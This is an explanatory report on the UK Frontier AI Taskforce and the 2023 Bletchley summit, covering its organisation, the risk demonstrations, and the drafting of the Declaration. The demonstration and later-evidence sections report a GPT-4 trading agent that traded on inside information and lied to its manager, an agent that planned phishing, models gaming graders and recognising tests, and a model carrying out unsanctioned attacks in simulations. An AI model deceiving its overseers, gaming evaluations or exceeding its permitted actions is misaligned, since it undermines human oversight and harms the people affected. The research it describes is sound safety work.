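# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

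## How the summit was prepared and who did what

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small research team inside the British government that spent the summer and autumn of 2023 studying the risks of the most capable AI models. It supplied technical material for the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries attended, along with AI companies, academics and some civil society groups. During the summit, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

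The summit's subject was "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defines this as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and whose capabilities equal or surpass those of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that mostly meant large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. A UK government discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes whenever a stronger model comes out.

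### Where the Taskforce came from

The Taskforce started with several jobs, and safety was probably not the main one. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". Foundation models are trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many uses. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, focused more on competitiveness than safety. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months, and the Taskforce would build "sovereign" national capability. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. While they looked for a chair, Matt Clifford advised them on its development. Clifford ran an investment firm for technology founders and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder. TIME later credited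 him with helping to design the Taskforce.

The emphasis had shifted by June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to terms that included selling personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.

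On 7 September the team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement, said the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The statement still listed public sector uses of frontier models, an older aim, among the team's tasks.

### From May to October 2023

- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
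- 7 June: Sunak announced an autumn summit on the day of a White House meeting with President Biden, in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.
- 12 June: Sunak told London Tech Week that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.
- 18 June: Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce.
- 10 August: Sunak named Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives for the summit.
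- 4 September: The UK government published five objectives, and Black and Clifford opened formal talks with countries and companies.
- 7 September: The Taskforce changed its name and published its first progress report.
- 16 October: The organisers published the programme, as the document list of the AI Safety Summit (2023) shows.
- 25 October: The government published its discussion paper on frontier AI, a date the UK government gave in the chair's statement after the summit.
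- 26 October: Sunak, speaking at the Royal Society, announced the AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October: The Taskforce published its second progress report. More than 100 organisations published an open letter criticising the summit.
- 31 October: The government issued the final version of its summary of pre-summit consultation.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the May meeting, drawing on two people with knowledge of it. After some polite talk about economic opportunity, Sunak surprised his guests by turning to risk. He asked why they had signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to the summit. However, the government's release of 7 June dates that warning to the previous week, which is after the meeting. Perhaps Sunak had heard of the statement early, or perhaps TIME's sources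 combined two conversations. There is little doubt that the group discussed risk, since the official statement of 24 May also says they talked about dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

The five objectives set in September guided the work that followed. They were a shared understanding of frontier risks and the need to act; a continuing process for international collaboration; measures that individual organisations should take; areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models; and a demonstration that developing AI safely would let people use it for good around the world. The Taskforce's expertise was most relevant to understanding the risks and researching how to evaluate models. The other three objectives were largely matters for diplomats, companies and policy officials.

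### The diplomats, the researchers and the department

Clifford and Black led the diplomacy. Their job, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, was to rally countries, companies and experts behind a shared approach. Black had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's "sherpa", a leader's personal negotiator, for the G7 and G20. Clifford knew the AI companies, and the government noted that few people from the private sector had held such a diplomatic post.

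The Taskforce supplied technical content, mainly the short demonstrations it used to open the summit's discussions. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning professor, was its research director. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, directed the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers.

Officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also housed the Taskforce, handled the summit's policy and logistics. The department's permanent secretary answered for the Taskforce's spending and its ministers answered to Parliament, while Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. A week after the summit, Emran Mian, the director general responsible for digital technologies, said in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that the officials who had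 set up the summit also fed into the G7's work on AI.

The arrangement was less clear to outsiders at the time. On the day Clifford and Black were appointed, the law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still listed who in government was in charge as an open question. Time was also short. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports that Clifford called it "remarkable" to have done so much in the ten weeks since the summit was announced. That figure cannot be right, because Sunak had announced the summit 21 weeks before it opened. Ten weeks is roughly how long Clifford had been in the department, by his own account to MPs.

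Three links between the diplomats and the researchers are on record. Clifford had helped to shape the Taskforce before it had a chair. From September he was vice-chair of its advisory board, and ministers told Parliament that his appointment was meant "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that it and the department's summit team had between them visited or engaged with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level.

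That last figure covers both teams together and may count a visit and a senior-level call equally. Neither progress report lists the countries or shows which of them met a Taskforce researcher. Clifford and Mian did not provide these details when they gave evidence to MPs, and the documents don't show how often the advisory board met or whether Taskforce staff briefed the negotiators. The two teams probably worked closely, since they shared a department and a senior figure, but the public evidence for this is mostly about how they were organised.

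Clifford's closeness to the companies has since attracted criticism. Anthropic hired him in September 2026, and openDemocracy wrote of a "sovereign gamekeeper" turned "international poacher". The move is weak evidence of how he negotiated three years earlier, but critics of the industry's influence on the summit can cite it as an example.

### Building a research team in eighteen weeks

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth decided to track progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of more than 50 years in its first progress report. By 30 October the total was 150 years, according to the second report, *Frontier AI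 Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023).

The total is an odd measure, because ten people with fifteen years' experience each and fifty people with three years each produce the same figure, and neither report gives a headcount. It also does not separate full-time staff from people who, like Gal, kept a university post. Still, the Taskforce was clearly gaining experienced staff. Early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run a large public exercise to find flaws in AI models, joined the same month to work on social harms. Hogarth wrote that the government could not match industry salaries, so it competed "on mission".

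The Taskforce could not have produced material for the summit in time by hiring alone, so it also bought in work and borrowed staff from other organisations. By 30 October it had 11 partners. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and act independently. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research worked on deceptive behaviour and the loss of human control. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to develop tests of social effects, while OpenMined built tools for giving researchers access to models. The other partners were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND and Redwood Research. Mian told MPs that this was a small set of organisations, some of them very small, and that the government had not tried to do everything in-house.

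The Taskforce argued that a neutral party was needed so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". Its dependence on people from those companies, and on partners such as ARC Evals that had already tested models for them, is in slight tension with that argument. It is hard to see an alternative on this timetable, since few people outside the industry and organisations close to it had ever evaluated such a model. Computing power was also a constraint. The Taskforce helped to launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, but the machine did not yet exist when the delegates met.

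### Why only frontier AI

In its introduction, the government singled out two risks for the summit. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that might not act as people intended.

One reason for this narrow scope was timing. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected models released in 2024 to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. The other reason was to avoid duplication. The G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and national regulators were already addressing bias, misinformation and automation, whereas the most extreme risks had no dedicated forum. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank,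 found the choice understandable given the unusual challenges of frontier AI, but said it did not justify neglecting older kinds of system.

Critics attacked both the term and the priorities behind it. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called "frontier model" an undefinable, moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* repeated the remark before the summit. The Institute for Government (2023) recorded complaints about a "doom-laden" concern with hypothetical risks. Strait was right that the target moves, since the government defined it relative to the best models of the day. His charge that it leaves out existing models fits the final wording less well, because a model only had to match the best to qualify, so the leading chatbots of 2023 were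 included. The definition did leave out the far larger number of ordinary systems that score loan applications or sift job candidates.

The government's position on that point shifted, or at least its language did. The introduction said that other processes could best deal with bias and discrimination. A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk and that one of the summit's roundtables had covered it. The summit was therefore somewhat broader than the introduction had suggested, although Clifford agreed that catastrophic risk had been the main focus.

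### A hundred guests and an open letter

The government limited attendance to around 100 people. The introduction cited a need for "small and focused discussion" among participants who had already thought about the subject. Verdict reported that Clifford, on social media, attributed the limit to the small size of the venue. Both reasons may be true, but the venue's size explains only why few people could attend, not how they should be chosen.

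An open letter of 30 October complained about who was included in the summit (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including the American and European trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. Some signatories had recently advised the government, including Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had been interim chair of the advisory board of its data ethics centre.

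The letter described the summit as a "missed opportunity" and a "closed door event". It argued that the meeting had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the companies building frontier systems were helping to write their own rules. It called for the agenda to include present harms, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing, and argued that tackling these would lay the groundwork for managing future risks.

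MPs put the complaint to Mian on 8 November. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone". He also said that the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical groups worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Mian said the government had published the names of the civil society organisations that attended, and that they did not all belong to one camp. He added that companies worked on bias too.

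Mian's answer is somewhat persuasive against the charge that the debate was one-sided, but less so against the charge of exclusion. The TUC's Kate Bell had complained that unions lacked proper representation, and Mian did not mention unions or address the worry about companies shaping the rules, which was perhaps the letter's most serious point.

The government's other defence was the consultation it had held beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which summarises that consultation, lists 24 events, most of them attended by a minister, with hundreds of participants and partners that included the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Participants broadly agreed with the risks that the summit would address, and also raised deepfakes, lost jobs, discrimination and autonomous weapons. The summary states that a view in it might come from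 a single participant, and that the organisers did not ask for evidence or check for consensus.

It is doubtful that these events could have changed much. The government had promised that four official workshops would feed directly into planning, but it fixed the summit's objectives on 4 September and published the programme on 16 October. Two of the workshops, at techUK and the Royal Society, took place after the programme came out. The nearest thing to a visible result is a request for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk. The summit later commissioned a similar expert report, but it is not known whether the request led to it. Many people who were not invited to the summit went instead to the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the country that covered subjects beyond frontier safety.

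### China, and the division into two days

When Sunak announced the summit in June, he spoke of "likeminded allies", which did not obviously include China. Whether China would be invited was still an open question in August. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had meanwhile argued for an invitation in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, writing that the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance.

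Sunak faced opposition from his own party over inviting China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider and urged him to work with allies rather than with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak kept to his decision, arguing that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to include China. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that Beijing had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). China attended and signed the summit's declaration. Julian David, head of the trade association techUK, told Computer Weekly that he had wondered whether "people like us" would do better alone, but had concluded that they would not.

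The programme also partly met Truss's objection by keeping China out of the most sensitive conversation. Clifford explained the design to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The first day was a broad discussion of how to identify and reduce risks, and included China fully. The second day had two parallel meetings. The technology secretary chaired one, where ministers from all 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission the expert report. Sunak chaired the other, where allied governments and nine AI companies discussed letting governments test models before release. Clifford said the organisers had always intended a session for allies only, and added the wider ministerial meeting once they saw how much the first day would leave to discuss.

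The Chinese minister did not appear at the public events on the second day, so some observers concluded that China had stayed away or had refused to accept testing. Clifford denied any disagreement. He argued that this kind of safety testing was intrusive and required governments with shared values and long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so they operated "in two separate universes".

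Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP who supported the invitation, pointed out that this could change, and asked what it would mean for the world if China stayed outside the testing arrangements. Clifford's argument works best for models that a company runs on its own computers and can withhold from a country. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, since people abroad can get those whether or not the developer has customers there. Clifford named open release as one of the hardest questions the summit had left unresolved. He told Bell that China already controlled its companies more strictly than any Western country did. He hoped that standards would converge over time, but thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime.

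## What the Taskforce showed delegates

On 1 November, the Frontier AI Taskforce opened each of the summit's first roundtables with a demonstration of about ten minutes. The roundtables covered the risks of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress in what models can do. Two days earlier, the Taskforce had predicted that its demonstrations would be the "most compelling and nuanced presentations" of frontier AI risk by any government. It hoped they would raise awareness of the need for countries to act together before more capable systems arrived.

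Journalists could not attend the roundtables, and the public learned little at the time about what delegates saw. A week later Dawn Butler, an MP on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the committee's members could have the presentations. Mian said only that he would respond later. The fullest account came in February 2024, when *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) summarised the work and attributed the Taskforce's research to the Institute.

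In that account, the Institute said it had presented its demonstrations of societal harm and loss of control at the summit. It described the misuse work as research done beforehand, so delegates may have seen only part of it. It mentioned a session on unpredictable progress but gave no details.

### Hogarth's address and the discussion paper

Hogarth also spoke to delegates on the first day. Computer Weekly reports that he compared AI with medicines and nuclear power, which had both needed rules to make them safe. He said the computing power behind AI had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, and that some experts feared "catastrophic consequences" from uncontrolled advances. He worried that people would learn to build advanced systems faster than they learned to manage them, and called the lack of understanding "quite striking", according to Data Center Dynamics.

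Hogarth told delegates that beliefs in the room about the risks varied widely and that nobody there knew for sure whether the next jump in computing power would bring new capabilities or harms. He based his case for action on that uncertainty and presented the Taskforce as a way to reduce it through "empiricism and rigour".

*Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper the UK government published a week before the summit, makes the same argument at greater length. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and it gets steadily better at this as developers add computing power and data. However, nobody can reliably predict which new abilities will come with the improvement. The paper says the computing power used for training grew by a factor of 55 million over a decade, more than five times Hogarth's figure. The two figures may measure different things, but the argument works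 with either.

The paper is fairly frank about the limits of 2023's models, which gave wrong answers with confidence and did worse when someone reworded a familiar question. Its coverage of the risks is more selective. It acknowledges that some experts think the risks are overstated, but says that it focuses on the evidence for them.

It is not clear who wrote the paper. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three parts: the main paper, a report on security risks to 2025 that drew on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios to 2030. It credits the scenarios to the Government Office for Science but names no author for the other two parts. Eight outside experts reviewed the main paper, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, but the government said the paper represented neither their views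 nor official policy.

The Taskforce probably did not lead the writing of the paper. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) called the demonstrations the Taskforce's work but credited the paper to "the UK government". Taskforce staff may still have contributed, and the paper had at least one link to the Taskforce through Bengio, who also sat on its advisory board.

### Career advice for teenagers

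The societal harm demonstration included a new test of whether a language model gives different career advice to people from different backgrounds. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with a range of school interests, hobbies and personalities. They varied each teenager's sex and also the parents' jobs, which they used to represent social class. The model played the role of a friend who had got to know the teenager over time, a role some apps also play, and recommended a main career.

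In the example the AI Safety Institute published, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

A gap of 80 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, although the Institute did not say how many times it ran the test or which model it used. The result also comes from a single profile, presumably one of the more striking. The Institute said that advice could differ by sex too, but gave no figures. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the model gave "less ambitious" advice to working-class users. That description is debatable here, since many people would consider historian an ambitious choice. The more serious problem is that the parents' income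 changed the answer so much when the child's interests stayed the same. Human careers advisers may do the same, but the test did not compare the model with them.

The researchers also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, using newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

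### A trading agent and a phishing agent

For its demonstration on loss of control, the Taskforce relied on outside partners who studied AI agents, which are models set up to plan and take actions towards a goal. Apollo Research supplied an example in which GPT-4 acted as a trader for a fictional company in a text simulation.

The researchers gave the agent tools for trading and sending email, and told it that insider trading was illegal. An "employee" then sent messages suggesting that the company might go bankrupt, and a "colleague" passed on a secret tip about a coming merger. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance, it often lied. It wrote in a private notepad for its reasoning that it was better not to admit what it had done.

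Nobody had told the agent to break the law or lie. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) concluded that more capable systems that deceive their overseers could lead to a loss of human control. However, the researchers had built the pressure into the scenario and had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, acknowledged this in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. He found it "a little bit soothing" that the case had been fairly hard to find, and described the deception as "more of an accident" than a plot.

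The 70% figure is the rate at which one model misbehaved in one situation, which researchers had picked because models misbehave in it. It shows that a model already on sale could behave this way, but it cannot show how often a trading agent would do so at a real firm, a limit the AI Safety Institute acknowledged.

The other main example came from METR, formerly ARC Evals. Its researchers told an agent to steal a university student's login details through phishing, a scam that tricks someone into giving away private information. The student had volunteered for the test. The agent wrote its own plan, and in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email. It then failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.

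The Institute concluded from this that a model with the right setup could make and carry out a plan "without human intervention". That slightly overstates the result, which is better evidence about planning than about carrying plans out. The attack did not work, and the Institute's own description of the test mentions a human overseer who intervened, if only minimally. The Institute added that agents regularly got stuck and were not good enough to fool people.

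Redwood Research contributed a small experiment which suggested that a weaker model cannot reliably supervise a more capable one.

### The research on misuse

In its pre-summit research on misuse, the Taskforce mainly studied whether language models would help people with little skill do harm. It worked with the security company Trail of Bits to divide a cyberattack into stages and then into separate tasks. Specialists scored how well a model did each task compared with an expert. The AI Safety Institute concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" on which models at the time could make a novice faster or more capable.

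The question was whether models improved people's performance, but the study did not measure how well people did the tasks without a model. A model might do half as well as an expert on a task and still be no use to a novice who could find the same help online. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish that case from a dangerous one.

A comparison with web search found that in many cases language models and search engines gave people broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. The models' advantage was that they could coach people and help when a step went wrong. But they were also often wrong, and the Institute thought this might leave some novices worse off than if they had used no model. Separate work with the company Faculty found that people with little skill could get past the models' safeguards.

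Taskforce researchers also looked at how quickly models were improving. They put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The low starting point suggests that these were not ordinary multiple-choice questions, since guessing among four options would score about 25%. The test did not cover the practical part of laboratory work. The result would have suited the session on unpredictable progress, but it is not known whether delegates saw it there.

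### Evidence or persuasion

Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of the material had not been peer reviewed or held to the full scientific rigour the government would want, and that the researchers recognised this. The AI Safety Institute later wrote that the purpose was to show a broad audience the state of the field and hint at what was coming, "not to present robust evaluations research".

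Those are reasonable aims for a ten-minute slot, but they don't fit well with the other descriptions. Before the summit the Taskforce had said it wanted to raise awareness of risk, and afterwards Hogarth wrote that part of the goal had been to "ground the discussion in the evidence". A presenter can raise awareness with only the most striking cases, but needs to show typical ones as well to ground a discussion in evidence. The published examples tend to be striking ones, though the failed phishing attempt was hardly alarmist and the written summaries include most of the necessary caveats. It is not known whether the presenters stated these caveats as clearly in the room.

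### Whether it moved delegates

The government gave the demonstrations more credit after the summit than at its close. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued on 2 November, records that participants exchanged views and recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The passage mentions the discussion paper but not the demonstrations. A week later, a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), repeated this almost word for word but added that the Taskforce's demonstrations and the paper had informed the attendees.

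This may well be true, but the department making the statement also housed the Taskforce, and it gave no example of anyone who had changed their mind. The list of pressing risks is some evidence against a large effect, because it includes misuse and loss of control, which had been the government's priorities since before the summit. It leaves out societal harm, although the demonstration of that risk had some of the clearest numbers.

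The roundtable chairs' notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention the demonstrations at all. Some of their points do resemble what the Taskforce had found:

| Roundtable and chair | Point in the chair's summary | Closest Taskforce work |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Current models make attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people | The cyber study's "limited number of tasks" |
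| Loss of control: Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current systems generally fail when asked to plan over time towards a goal | The unfinished phishing attempt |
| Society: Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Tests should include social measures and real-world context | The career-advice test |
| Unpredictable progress: Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Abilities are far beyond what many predicted a few years ago | Possibly the microbiology questions |

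The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because delegates could have taken the same points from elsewhere. The discussion paper had already described agents getting stuck and failing at crucial steps, and many of those present had worked on these subjects for years. The notes also differ from the demonstrations on one point. Teo's summary refers to *future* systems that might consider actions their developers did not intend, although Apollo had just presented a current model doing something similar. The example may have made little impression, or the participants may have sensibly declined to read much into a simulation.

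Only Clifford described how an audience reacted to a particular demonstration. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that most observers of the career-advice test felt developers needed to deal with the problem in the next generation of models, and that companies broadly accepted this. He had helped organise the event and raised the example to rebut reports that it had excluded bias, but his account is specific and is the best evidence that a demonstration had some effect.

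Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, is the clearest example of a delegate who said the day had affected her views. Asked whether the roundtables had changed her mind, she replied that they "made me believe we need to regulate as fast as we can", according to Computer Weekly. Her reasons came from the discussion, in which she had heard companies say they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She compared their accounts of their own safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She did not mention the demonstrations in the remarks Computer Weekly reported. The Netherlands was helping to negotiate the EU's AI Act at the time, so she may already have favoured regulation.

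Participants did not agree about the risks either. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement". Some participants feared extinction, some thought the dangers were mild, and others, including Martin, saw a series of separate and manageable problems. He praised the government's written analysis of the risks as credible but did not discuss the demonstrations.

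Hogarth went further in February 2024, writing that the effort to ground the summit in evidence had led nine companies to agree to government testing and ministers to make the Taskforce permanent. The Taskforce's work over the summer may have persuaded ministers, but the demonstrations at Bletchley could not have, because Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October, six days before delegates saw them. Three of the companies had already promised access to their models in June.

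### Later evidence on the same questions

Cyber capability has grown most clearly. The AI Security Institute, as the Taskforce is now called, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models in late 2023 could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time. This fits the Taskforce's cautious conclusion that they could help a novice with only a few things. By the time of the report the figure was 50%, and in 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Anthropic's Claude Mythos later became the first model to complete the Institute's simulated cyber range, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

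In biology the results are mixed. The Institute reported considerable progress by AI models at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the kind of test that the Taskforce had lacked. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This supports the suspicion that rising scores on written questions overstate what a beginner can do in the laboratory with a model's help. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

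Agents have become far more capable than the one that could not finish its phishing attack. Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the Institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* says the International AI Safety Report of early 2026 still judged that agents could not act alone for long enough to make loss of control a reality, but found that the time they could act alone was "lengthening rapidly".

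The question raised by the trading agent, whether a model will break rules to complete its task, remains open. In July 2026 Apollo Research noted that visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in frontier models, but found that a common training method made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward. In September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models did. Such experiments are also harder to interpret than in 2023 because models have become better at recognising tests, so a current model might refuse to act on the insider tip only because it had detected the test.

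## What the Bletchley Declaration says and how it was agreed

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the day the Taskforce gave its demonstrations. In this short statement, the countries at the summit set out their concerns about frontier AI and how they planned to respond. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

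The Bletchley Declaration first describes AI in general as an enormous opportunity and notes that it is already used in housing, employment, health and justice. It then lists concerns including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and calls all of them "critically important".

The Bletchley Declaration turns to frontier AI only after that, and defines it much as the British government had before the summit. It also includes some "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, if its capabilities could cause harm. The risks it names are deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The strongest sentence warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". One reason the countries gave for concern was that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

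The declaration says that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. It encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but only as far as is "context-appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of room to decide what to disclose. It sets no deadline and gives no one the job of checking that they do this.

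The countries committed to identifying the risks they shared and building a scientific understanding of them. They also committed to developing their own policies in response, working with others where appropriate. This policy work also covers transparency from companies, tools for testing models and expertise inside governments. The countries agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

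### Twenty-eight countries and no legal force

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration, according to its official text. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the total as 29 governments, counting the EU as one. Mexico is not on the Declaration's list, but a statement the UK government issued a day later includes it among the countries represented. Neither document gives a reason for the difference. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

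None of the countries took on a legal duty. When Dawn Butler asked whether the Declaration was binding, Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was a communiqué and "not a treaty", and that it created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. The wording of the Declaration fits that description, since the countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly break it.

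Ciaran Martin wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that the word "summit" may have raised false expectations. He said it made people imagine exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning, when Bletchley was more of a conference.

### The talks with Beijing

Clifford and Black opened formal talks with other countries on 4 September, and a draft was circulating six weeks later. Clifford said in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that Britain wanted a global agreement that included China and a closer one among Western countries. He said the organisers had expected from the start that the global part would be "thin". He also told MPs that the organisers had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level".

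Clifford travelled to Beijing with others from the summit team and found the talks easier than expected, "much more pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI described the risks, including models that copy themselves and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in almost the same terms as their Western counterparts, so the negotiators did not have to invent a shared vocabulary. Jordan Schneider, who was interviewing Clifford, was less surprised by the similarity because he thought the Chinese discussion had grown out of the Western one.

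The timing may also have helped. Clifford, one of the negotiators, thought China was willing to talk partly because it felt far behind in AI when American limits on chip exports seemed to be working. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that even this thin agreement would have been possible by May 2024, though he added that this might be too pessimistic.

### How the wording became milder

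In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. Comparing the passages they quoted with the final text gives some idea of what changed.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
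| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Systems whose developers bear most responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Measures for testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The final text kept the word "catastrophic", which was probably what Britain cared about most, but dropped "dangerous", which appears at least four times in the quoted parts of the draft. The wording on control changed the most. The draft raised the possibility of AI systems that try to gain influence, whereas the final version could describe an ordinary design fault. It is not clear which countries asked for these changes.

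The European Commission wanted the text to fit its own legislation, according to the same report. The final version allows countries to classify risks under their own legal frameworks, which suits the EU's AI Act. It also recommends considering a "pro-innovation" approach, the term Britain used for its own policy.

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Clifford where agreement had been hardest to reach. Clifford would not discuss the negotiations but named three questions that remained unsettled.

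One disputed issue was open-source models, which developers release in full for anyone to use and adapt. Supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents argue that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. Clifford said the issue had come up in the communiqué as well as the roundtables, but the final text does not mention it.

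Countries also disagreed about how much "safety" should cover, particularly whether it included bias and unequal economic effects. The Declaration acknowledges these harms near the beginning and then sets an agenda for frontier risk alone. This gave both sides something, but most of the work that followed was on frontier risk.

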